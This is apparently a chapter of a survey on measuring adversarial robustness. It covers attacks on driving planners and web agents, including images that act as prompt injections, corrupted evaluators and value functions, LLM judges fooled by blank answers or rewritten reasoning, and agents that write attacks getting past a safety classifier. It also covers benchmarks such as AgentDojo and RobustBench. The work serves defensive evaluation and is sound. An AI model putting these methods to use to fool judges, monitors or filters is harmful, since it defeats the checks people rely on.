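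Projected gradient descent shifted the steering by 0.42 on the car's scale. Projecting false lane lines onto the road shifted it by 0.27, and overwriting the steering command shifted it by 0.72. The projected gradient descent attack also ran on the car's computer and cut the frame rate by 68.5%. That slowdown probably explains little of the steering error, because slowing the car's software by a similar amount without the attack shifted the steering by less than 0.1.

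The tests show that perturbed images can change how a physical car steers, but they provide little evidence about optimised perturbations. According to the reported settings, each attack started from random noise of up to 1 unit per input value, roughly 57 of the 255 levels in an image. It then took ten optimisation steps of 0.01, which could add at most 0.1 units of change. Random noise may therefore have caused much of the steering deviation, and the researchers did not measure whether that deviation led to collisions. The attacker also needed existing access to the car's software, and could have used it to overwrite the steering directly.

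### The agent as a graph

A web agent has no braking distance, but its later components can also absorb an error or pass it on. The Agent Robustness Evaluation framework, by Wu and colleagues, measures how much gets through at each point. In their graph of the agent, each arrow, or edge, e has a weight

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)].

Here c is the output that the edge carries in a given run, such as a caption or an action, and E is the average over runs. AdvIn(c), the adversarial influence of c, is the highest attack success rate that c could cause if the attacker tampered with nothing further along and the later components followed c perfectly. In a predictable environment, AdvIn(c) is either 0 or 1. A caption scores 1 if a policy that followed it exactly would achieve the attacker's goal.

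Suppose an attacker corrupts the captioner, and 80% of its captions direct the policy toward the attacker's goal. The edge from the captioner to the policy then has a weight of 0.8. If the policy follows those captions half the time, only 40% of its actions can lead to the goal, so the attacker's influence is halved and the edge leaving the policy has a weight of 0.4.

The first weight stays at 0.8 even though half the bad captions don't affect this policy, because they might all affect a different one. A developer who replaces the policy can therefore keep the captioner's measurement and remeasure only the later steps. An unused edge counts as 0, so steps that don't always happen have lower weights. If an evaluator accepts 40% of first attempts, the edge into the second attempt can weigh at most 0.6.

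In this framework, adding a component that receives only trusted information will usually lower the weights after it, because the component blocks some bad outputs. If the component processes the seller's photo or text, however, it adds an edge with a weight of 1 through which he can attack the agent. The weights don't show how these effects will combine. The same false caption may mislead a policy and its evaluator in the same runs, so multiplying their separate error rates could badly underestimate the risk.

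### One photo and 200 tasks

Wu and colleagues applied the framework to VWA-Adv, a set of 200 attack tasks on a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. They started from ordinary tasks that a good agent had completed without interference, chose an image or text the agent had encountered, and gave the attacker a different goal. A program then checked the site's final state or the agent's answer to determine whether the attacker had achieved that goal.

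In the image attacks, the attacker could change one picture, which covered less than 5% of the page, by at most 16/256 per pixel value. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the policy. In the two rows where the attacker had no access to the parameters, he optimised the image on several CLIP models and relied on it also working against the target.

| Source of the policy's information about the image | Attacker's access | Captions corrupted | Attacker's goal achieved |
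|---|---|---|---|
| Open captioner | Full | 92% | 31% |
| Captions by GPT-4o itself | None | 38% | 19% |
| Screenshot only | None | No captions | 10% |

The policy blocked about two-thirds of the influence from the open captioner and half of the influence from GPT-4o's own captions. The difference may come from the wording of the captions. With full access to the open captioner, the attacker could make it output a complete instruction, such as one to choose the attacker's item whatever the user requested, which turns a photo into a prompt injection. The transfer attack on GPT-4o could only aim for descriptions, such as a phone of another colour, which are harder to recognise as an attack.

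Text that the attacker added directly to the page succeeded 40% of the time, so attacking an open captioner through a photo worked almost as well as writing an instruction on the page. With the older GPT-4V as the policy, the captioner attack succeeded 67% of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give untrusted instructions less weight.

A separate test helps to explain the 10% for screenshots. The researchers put one altered picture and three ordinary ones on a blank page and asked the model to pick the one that matched the attacker's description. The attack worked 29% of the time when the picture was 128 pixels across in a 2,048-pixel screenshot, and 55% when it was 256 pixels across in a 512-pixel one. Adding text that correctly described the original picture cut these rates to 13% and 38%. Accurate text can therefore make the attack less effective, but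 sellers who write their own descriptions can omit details that contradict the altered picture, such as the fact that a lamp is plastic.

### Checks that the attacker can reach

Wu and colleagues then added an evaluator to the agent with the open captioner. If the evaluator rejected the policy's first attempt, the policy got a second. In a separate version, a value function scored up to three candidate actions at each step.

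The researchers gave the corrupted caption to each component they attacked and a true caption to the others. The table shows how often the attacker achieved their goal.

| Agent | Only the policy attacked | Policy and added component attacked | Only the added component attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 31% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| With evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| With value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

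The policy produced bad first attempts in 31% of all runs, and the sound evaluator accepted bad first attempts in 18% of all runs. Second attempts added another 7 points, for the total of 25%. When the evaluator also received the false caption, it accepted bad first attempts in 21% of all runs. It also rejected some good attempts and wrote comments that pushed the policy toward the attacker's goal, so second attempts added about 15 points instead of 7.

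When only the evaluator was attacked, the policy acted correctly at first, but the evaluator's bad advice then led it to act wrongly. The attack on the value function worked through the choice among actions. The agent had to propose several different actions at each step, including some to which the policy gave low probability, and the corrupted value function could give one of those the highest score. The more actions an agent considers, the more chances there are for a corrupted value function to rank a bad one highest.

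An added check therefore helps only if the attacker can't reach it. The evaluator used the same underlying model in both conditions, so it was sound in this experiment because its caption was true. A shopping agent gains little from asking a second model whether it bought a brass lamp if both models rely on the same captioner. A separate image reader would help, but the seller may be able to attack that too. Replacing suspicious captions with GPT-4o's stopped nearly all of the original captioner attacks. But the transfer attack corrupts 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so a seller who adapts could still succeed up to 38% of the time.

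The size of these effects is uncertain. On 200 tasks, the rise from 31% to 36% is a difference of ten tasks, which could be due to chance. The gap between a sound check and an attacked one is less likely to be due to chance, at 11 percentage points for the evaluator and 12 for the value function. These results are a lower limit on the risk, because a better attack might do more harm.

Driving planners that generate several possible paths and use a learned scoring component to choose among them have a similar weakness. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked that component on recorded driving scenes. Perturbing each frame separately led to a collision rate of 38.4%, and using one fixed printed-style patch led to a rate of 13.6%. One planner, GTRS-Dense, collided in at most 3.7% of scenes with the patch but collided much more often under the frame-by-frame attack, so its low rate reflects the difficulty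 of making one patch work across all scenes.

### Repetitions on other agents

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* retested the VWA-Adv attack in October 2026 on four other agent set-ups built on open models. An attack counted as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item. The attack succeeded 9% to 16% of the time, compared with the original 31%.

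Stricter scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues had also checked the final outcome. The retest used different policies, gave the attacker a different goal and excluded cases where the agent would have chosen the attacker's item anyway. Two of the agents had no captioner, so the researchers aimed the attack at the model's written reasoning instead.

The retest does show a way for an attack to fool the model without producing the action the attacker wanted. Many web agents number the items on a page, and the model writes a command such as "click 3". If the lamp seller optimises his photo to produce that command but his listing is fifth when the buyer's agent arrives, the agent clicks on another seller's lamp. The VWA-Adv attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time when the layout or the neighbouring items differed from those used in the optimisation.

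The paper's own attack, WebMirage, deals with this by rearranging the page during optimisation and updating the target number each time. It also analyses the agent's code to find which words of the model's reply the software uses. The rest, mostly reasoning, never reaches the browser. Targeting only the words the software uses shortened the target from 88 tokens to fewer than 10 on average and raised the success rate from 70% to 92%.

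In tests with one agent on 13 websites, 90.0% of attacks got the agent to select the attacker's item, and 86.9% went on to the purchase, booking or other final outcome. The agent seldom reconsidered its choice, and most failures after selection came from pop-ups, login screens and pages that didn't load. Like the redesigned stop signs, WebMirage suggests that a failed attack on a whole system may show only that the attacker hadn't yet designed the attack for that system. However, the WebMirage attack requires full access to the agent's code and model, and the models tested were small.

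For newer proprietary models, the evidence is better for captions than for completed actions. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an existing attack, M-Attack, succeeded on 32% of captions by GPT-5, 71% by Gemini 2.5 and 3% by Claude 4.5. If an agent's policy received only those captions, the attack could succeed against the whole agent at most that often. A stronger attack could succeed more often.

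Adding agents to check one another's work doesn't reliably stop an error. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) tested injected messages in teams of agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-mini. The agents that reviewed others' work filtered out some of the harm from one kind of attack, but the teams rarely recovered once an injection had succeeded. The attacks used text, so the results are only indirect evidence about altered images.

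### Fooling learned judges directly

An attacker may be able to fool a judge without corrupting its caption. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language models that check answers to maths and other questions. One of them, General Verifier, accepted a single blank space as a correct answer to 66.8% of problems in a standard maths set. Models retrained to reject such empty answers almost never accepted them. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a comparison of 12 judges in which changing only the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

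Evaluators often read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so a compromised policy can mislead them through its reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting the reasoning while leaving the actions and observations unchanged could raise the rate at which judges judged failed web tasks successful by up to 90%.

Perturbed images can mislead judges too. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, attacked models that score pictures for quality or safety. Scoring rules differ from judge to judge, but many come down to yes-or-no questions about what a picture shows. The attack therefore looks for a perturbation δ of at most 8/255 that minimises

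−E[log P("Yes" | x + δ, q)] + λ · E[‖h(x + δ) − μ‖²].

The first average runs over questions q about the content the attacker wants the judge to recognise, such as "Is there a lamp?". In the second, h is the model's internal representation of the image, and μ is the average representation of pictures that already score well. This average runs over several scoring prompts, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. (It has nothing to do with the edge weights of the agent graph.)

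For unsafe pictures, the researchers chose questions that described an unrelated harmless scene. With full access to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack raised the average safety score from 28 to 83 out of 100 under one prompt and from 11 to 55 under another. An evaluator that checks whether a photo shows a brass lamp makes the same kind of judgement, so an open model in that role could be just as easy to mislead.

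The perturbations partly transferred to a larger Qwen model, where they raised image-quality scores by 4 to 11 points. On GPT-5 they raised the scores by less than one point. A change that small would hardly ever alter a decision, although the paper describes it as successfully deceiving a proprietary model. This resistance doesn't make GPT-5 a safe evaluator for an agent that uses an open captioner, because the seller can instead corrupt the caption GPT-5 receives.

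## How is the robustness of one component measured?

Robustness is hard to measure because ordinary use almost never reveals the failures a tester is looking for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. Testers therefore have to attack the component themselves, and a weak attack makes it look more robust than it is.

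### The standard procedure

For a classifier, the procedure has four steps:

1. State the threat model. Testers normally assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.
2. Choose a measure of distance and a budget small enough that the correct label stays the same.
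3. Attack every test input with several different kinds of attack, including one designed for this particular defence.
4. Report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under attack.

The exact robust accuracy on n test inputs is

(1/n) Σᵢ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ].

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the minimum runs over every permitted perturbation δ. One harmful perturbation is enough to turn an input's 1 into a 0. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing this number exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, which in practice rules it out for large models. An attack tries only some of the permitted perturbations, so it gives an upper bound. The true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured one but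 can't be higher. (A certificate gives a lower bound.)

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 lamp photos into brass and plastic and gets 940 right, for a clean accuracy of 94%. One attack makes it mislabel 340 of those 940, which leaves 60% correct. Another makes it mislabel 300 of them, which leaves 64%. If the first attack failed on 100 of those 300, the classifier labels only 500 photos correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy is at most 50%. The combined figure is the one to report because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on each photo.

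A report of robust accuracy has to include clean accuracy too. A classifier that labels every lamp "plastic" never changes its output under attack, so if 60% of the lamps are plastic, its robust accuracy is 60%.

### Three ways to measure a change

Researchers mostly use three measures of distance. The table applies them to three ways of changing the same four pixel values.

| Change to the four values | Largest single change | Euclidean length | Number of changed values |
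|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −2, +2, −2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| +3, −4, 0, 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| +10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so for the middle row it is √(9 + 16) = 5. The top row is the smallest change by the first two measures and the largest by the third. A limit on the largest single change suits faint noise spread over a whole photo, while a limit on the number of changed values suits an attacker who can alter a few pixels by any amount.

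A classifier can do well under one measure of the size of a change without doing well under the other. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photos in ten categories, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If each value can change by at most 8/255, the total change can have a Euclidean length of up to 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. But under that Euclidean budget, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, which is far more than 8/255.

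As the earlier discussion of malware showed, none of these measures suits every kind of input.

### Retrievers and policies

A retriever has no single correct label for a query, so testers usually report the share of queries that return at least one planted document in the top k results. The attacker's budget is the number and length of the documents they may add.

Measured attack success depends heavily on k, the number of top results counted. If planted passages reach the top 20 for 30 of 200 queries but the top five for only 6, attack success is 15% at k = 20 and 3% at k = 5. Testers should set k to the number of results the agent reads. The size of the collection also matters, because a planted passage has fewer competitors in a small one. The test queries should differ from those the attacker used in the optimisation, unless the threat model includes an attacker who knows the queries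 in advance. Search quality without an attack is the equivalent of clean accuracy.

For a policy, a wrong action at one step may not matter, so testers measure what happens over a whole run. They report either the reward the attack costs,

J(π) − J(π, ν),

or the fall in the share of tasks completed. J(π) is the policy's average total reward without an attack, and J(π, ν) is its average when the adversary ν interferes. A policy that scores 400 points in a game and 100 under attack has lost 300. Points in one game mean nothing in another, so task success is easier to compare.

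Like robust accuracy, these figures describe only one adversary, and a better one might reduce the policy's performance further. The budget also includes the share of camera frames the attacker may perturb, because an attacker who may perturb every frame is stronger than one who may perturb a quarter of them. Tests of physical attacks also need a harmless object for comparison, as in the robot-arm studies.

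### Gradient masking

The most common way to overestimate a classifier's robustness is to attack it using gradients that don't help find adversarial examples. A defence causes gradient masking if it deprives an attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier receives the photo. Changing a pixel from 100 to 101 has no effect, because both values round to 96. The gradient is therefore zero, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But changing the pixel from 100 to 105 changes the rounded value to 112, so an attacker who doesn't rely on the exact gradient can still find harmful changes.

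Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks, and seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers found three causes and a way round each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable slope, like the rounding above. The attacker runs the real defence forward, but computes the gradient as if that step were a smooth function that gives similar results. For a step that barely changes the photo, he can simply pretend it isn't there.
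- Some defences transform the input at random, so any single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages over many random draws, as he would for a sticker that a camera may see from different angles.
- Others run the input through a long loop of computation, in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that he can skip the loop.

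These techniques broke one of the seven defences partially and the other six completely, leaving those six with between 0% and 9% accuracy. Three of the six were designed to be combined with adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples, but these figures are for the defence alone. The two defences without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for it.

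### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of gradient masking. Each is a result that should be impossible if the attacks are working properly:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step one. The many-step attack can do everything the one-step attack does and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. Extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker unless the gradients are misleading him.
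- Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget. An attacker who may change a photo without limit can replace the plastic lamp with a picture of a brass one, so no classifier should survive.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Any of these signs is good evidence that a test has gone wrong. Later papers often treated their absence as proof that a defence was sound, but it is only weak evidence that the test worked. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

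### Tests designed for the defence

After 2018, researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks much more often. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 defences they selected from leading conferences, even though nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate under attack than an undefended baseline.

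The researchers who later broke these defences needed no new techniques. The original testers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then affect which outputs are kept, so the classifier's scores jump and their gradients are useless to an attacker. An attack can get past this by estimating the general trend of the scores from many nearby points instead of using the exact gradient.

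Another frequent mistake was to maximise the wrong quantity. An attack maximises a loss, but in several evaluations a high loss did not reliably mean a wrong label, so even a perfect search could have failed. Defences that try to detect adversarial examples invite a similar mistake, because the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector, and it is awkward to optimise for both at once. Tramèr and colleagues found it simpler to take an ordinary photo from another category and perturb the original image until the network's internal representation of it matched that of the photo. The classifier then puts the perturbed image in the wrong category, and the detector does not flag it.

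"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that no single attack would have sufficed for all 13 defences it examined and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The number of attacks a new defence has survived therefore matters less than whether somebody seriously tried to work out how to break it. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to stop believing in their own defence when evaluating it and to try as hard as they can to defeat it. They also suggest simple checks, such as doubling the number of attack steps. If the success rate rises, the original attack had not run for long enough.

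### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expertise, and results from different attacks are hard to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks with no settings to tune. AutoAttack addresses two faults of ordinary projected gradient descent.

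A gradient-based attack can fail because a badly chosen step size leaves it far from the best perturbation. It can also fail because the usual loss depends on how the classifier scales its scores. Suppose a classifier gives "brass" a score of 2 and "plastic" a score of 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of brass. If its developer multiplies all scores by 1,000, every label stays the same, but the probability of brass becomes so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then fails, even though the classifier is no more robust than before.

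AutoAttack has four parts:

1. Auto-PGD with the usual loss. This version of projected gradient descent starts with large steps. It halves them when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image so far.
2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, which divides the gap between the scores of the correct label and a wrong one by another gap between scores. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged. The attack tries nine wrong labels in turn.
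3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, where the first two parts look for the most harmful one within the budget.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square areas of the image, with up to 5,000 queries, and so can succeed where gradients are masked.

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. For 13 classifiers, the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

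AutoAttack became the default because anyone can run it with modest compute and compare results with everyone else's, and because a defender can't weaken it by choosing poor settings. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

### What RobustBench shows

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published image classifiers and records any stronger attacks that other researchers find. The table shows selected RobustBench results for CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255.

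| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no defence | 94.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Best current entry (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.7% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
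| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.3% | 18.5% | 7.4% |

Robust accuracy has risen from 44% to 74%, mainly through adversarial training with larger networks and hundreds of millions of synthetic images. But even with only ten categories in the task, an attacker can still change the label of about a fifth of all the photos by altering them in ways that are hard to see.

The lower rows show why testing with AutoAttack is only a minimum. MeanSparse, an extra operation inside the network, appeared to add 1.6 percentage points of robust accuracy. But when researchers adapted the attack to MeanSparse, the network did slightly worse than it had without MeanSparse.

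Harder tasks have lower scores. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best RobustBench entry scores 42.7%. For ImageNet, which has larger photos and 1,000 categories, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a top score of 62.1% at a budget of 4/255. That classifier also uses MeanSparse, whose scores on the CIFAR sets fell by two to three points under adapted attacks, so the 62.1% is probably a little high. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

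Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, and papers seldom report by how much. Bunzel compared 186 robust classifiers from the leaderboard with standard ones. Where a published accuracy existed for a standard classifier with exactly the same architecture, the robust versions were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and budget. The comparison is rough because the standard figures come from different papers and training recipes, but a company that expects few attacks might reasonably decide that robustness isn't worth the lost accuracy.

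### What the fixed budgets leave out

A classifier's score at a budget of 8/255 doesn't show how it would do at 16/255, the budget used in most of the transfer attacks on commercial models described earlier. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the budget, up to the point where every attack succeeds. The plot shows how quickly a defence fails as the budget grows, and a curve that levels off too early reveals masked gradients.

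The main leaderboards also leave out stickers, rotations and changes of colour, any of which a lamp seller could use. Athalye and colleagues note that training a model on attacks that cap the change to each input value gives only limited protection against attacks constrained in other ways. Carlini and colleagues think that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, so a poor score is more informative than a good one.

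RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack tests these reliably. Croce and colleagues note that such designs often obstruct attacks without making the classifier much more robust. The rule keeps the rankings meaningful, but someone who wants to protect an agent with a randomised filter will find no comparable score for it.

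For agents, the largest omission is models that write sentences or choose clicks, as the image reader in a shopping agent does. The entries are classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A developer can use the same procedure to test an image reader, but the entries' scores don't apply to it.

### Agents that break defences

Most components will never be tested with adaptive attacks if those attacks require an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models could carry them out instead. The benchmark has 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 are real research code, and 24 are published defences rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse.

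In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return the images altered by no more than the allowed amount. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The agent follows a human expert's routine in four steps: get the defended classifier to run, make it differentiable so that it yields gradients, try a one-step attack to check that the gradients are useful, and extend this to a many-step attack.

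Most attempts failed at an early stage. The best agent on real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run and 22 to yield gradients. Its one-step attack worked on 13, and it broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. The survival of those defences is therefore not evidence of robustness.

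The final version reports better results:

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Research-code defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models were almost equally good at the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. Exercises are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent attacks real code.

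The 37% understates the agents' skill in one respect, because some defences work and 100% may therefore be out of reach. For example, the classifier by Mądry and colleagues would narrowly count as unbroken under AutoAttack, since its accuracy under that attack, 44.0%, is just over half of its clean accuracy of 87.1%. In another respect the figure may overstate their skill, because researchers had already published attacks on several of the defences, and the models could have seen these in training. However, giving a model the relevant attack paper hardly improved its results.

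### Cheap attackers and what they change

These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier and probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) gives newer evidence from a related task, in which agents wrote general algorithms for attacking language models. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, started with more than 30 published methods and their results. It then proposed, programmed and tested new methods, using each result to plan the next one.

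One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe and could filter an agent's inputs. The best published method got 48% of 40 harmful test requests past it. Two independent runs of the attack-developing agent produced methods that got 75% and 80% past it. In another experiment, this agent developed methods on unrelated models, and one of those methods then succeeded in every attempted prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier automated method, after extensive tuning, had succeeded in 82%.

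The agents in *Claudini* mostly recombined and tuned known methods, and did much worse when they started with only one of them. Their results weaken the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but don't quite refute it. In *Claudini*, a computer could calculate how close each attempt had come to success. For many of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, that calculation was misleading. The original testers were misled by it, and somebody had to notice the problem first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also found that expert humans still regularly beat language-model defences that automated attacks could not.

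An agent's attack on one defence in *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so developers now have little excuse for testing a component only with standard attacks. *Claudini* proposes attacks written by agents as the minimum for testing any defence. An attack that succeeds within the budget shows that the defence can be broken, whoever or whatever wrote it. But if an agent's attack fails, the agent may only have been unable to get the code to run, so the tester should check how far it got before counting the defence as robust.

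Attackers can use the same agents, and each new model may find attacks that earlier ones missed. A robust accuracy measured in 2024 is still an upper bound on the true figure, which may be much lower. A developer who relies on such a number should repeat the test when stronger models appear, even if the component hasn't changed.

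## How is the robustness of a whole agent measured?

An agent test has to establish what the agent did, such as which lamp it bought or whose account it paid, whereas a classifier test only has to count wrong labels. The results also depend heavily on the attacker. In one study below, a fixed attack succeeds 0% of the time and an adaptive attack on the same agent succeeds 75% of the time.

A useful test therefore reports three things besides benign utility and targeted attack success:

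- Utility under attack, the share of attacked runs in which the agent still does the user's task correctly, with no harmful side effects.

- Exposure, the share of attacked runs in which the agent took in the altered content at all.
- The attacker's effort, meaning how many attempts he made and what feedback he got.

In the lamp example, the agent bought a suitable lamp in 80 of 100 undisturbed runs and the plastic lamp in 30 of 100 attacked runs. Suppose it bought a suitable lamp in 45 of the attacked runs and nothing in the other 25. The attack then lowered utility from 80% to 45%, a drop of 35 percentage points. If the altered photo appeared on the agent's screen in only 60 of the attacked runs, the attack succeeded in half of the runs where the photo appeared.

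### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a widely used benchmark with four simulated environments: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. That gives

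40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

security cases from 97 user tasks and 27 goals.

Testers put the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an email in the user's inbox. Every user task comes with a list of tool calls that solve it, and the list helps testers choose a place that an agent doing the task will read. After the run, ordinary code inspects the agent's answer and compares the environment before and after. One function checks whether the agent did the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker reached his goal.

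AgentDojo calculates benign utility over the 97 tasks, and utility under attack and targeted attack success over the 629 cases. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the complement of utility under attack as the "untargeted attack success rate". This would be 55% for the lamp agent, but the agent fails 20% of the time even without an attack, so the drop from benign utility to utility under attack is a better measure of the harm. If a tester tries several attacks on each case, AgentDojo can count the case as a success for the attacker when any of them works, much as a classifier test combines attacks.

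### Attacks that never arrive

Agents that do the same task often take different routes. *MobileProbe* (2026), a study of phone agents, points out that an attack at one fixed spot may then test one agent and miss another entirely. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate Android apps, deals with this by excluding runs in which the agent wasn't capable enough to reach the altered content. Its attack success rate is

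N_att / (N_total − N_rf),

where N_att is the number of runs in which the agent took a critical step toward the harm, N_total is the number of all runs and N_rf is the number of runs that never reached the attack.

Suppose one shopping agent reaches the altered listing in 90 of 100 runs and buys the plastic lamp in 18. A second agent, which is worse at navigation, reaches the listing in 20 of 100 runs and buys the lamp in 10. Over all runs, the second agent looks safer, at 10% against 18%. Among runs that reached the listing, however, the photo fooled the second agent 50% of the time and the first agent 20% of the time. A buyer choosing an agent today might care about the rate over all runs, but a developer who plans to improve the second agent's navigation needs the rate among runs that reached the listing.

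Delivery faults can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports that the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 62.8% in an earlier test to 0% after the researchers repaired the test software. The earlier rate came largely from faulty scoring and from attack text that never reached the agent. In the repaired test, the agent reached the text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it, so the 0% rate is real evidence about the model.

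An attack success rate of zero can also reflect inaction. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but in the transcripts the model often put off financial actions because the request lacked detail. The researchers switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act. Without a measure of utility, a tester could easily have mistaken the hesitation for resistance to the attacks.

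Results for one agent design may not hold for another, even with the same model. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) compared a single web agent with a team of agents, keeping the model, task, tools and browser fixed. One of their attacks uses web content to make the team's members pass a task around in circles. The attack had no effect on the single agent, but it succeeded 80% of the time on average against teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

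### One attempt or twenty

AgentDojo normally gives each attack one attempt. A seller can leave his listing up for months and try it on every agent that passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 5% chance and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how repeated attempts affect the success of attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five attack goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, January 2025).

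Independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 tries, so the formula overstates the effect of repetition here. This is probably because the goals differed in difficulty, and repetition helps little with a goal that the agent hardly ever carries out. In the extreme case, an attack that always works in one case out of 20 and never in the other 19 has an average success rate of 5%, and the rate is still 5% after 20 attempts at each case. A tester who runs each case once can't distinguish this from a 5% chance in every case.

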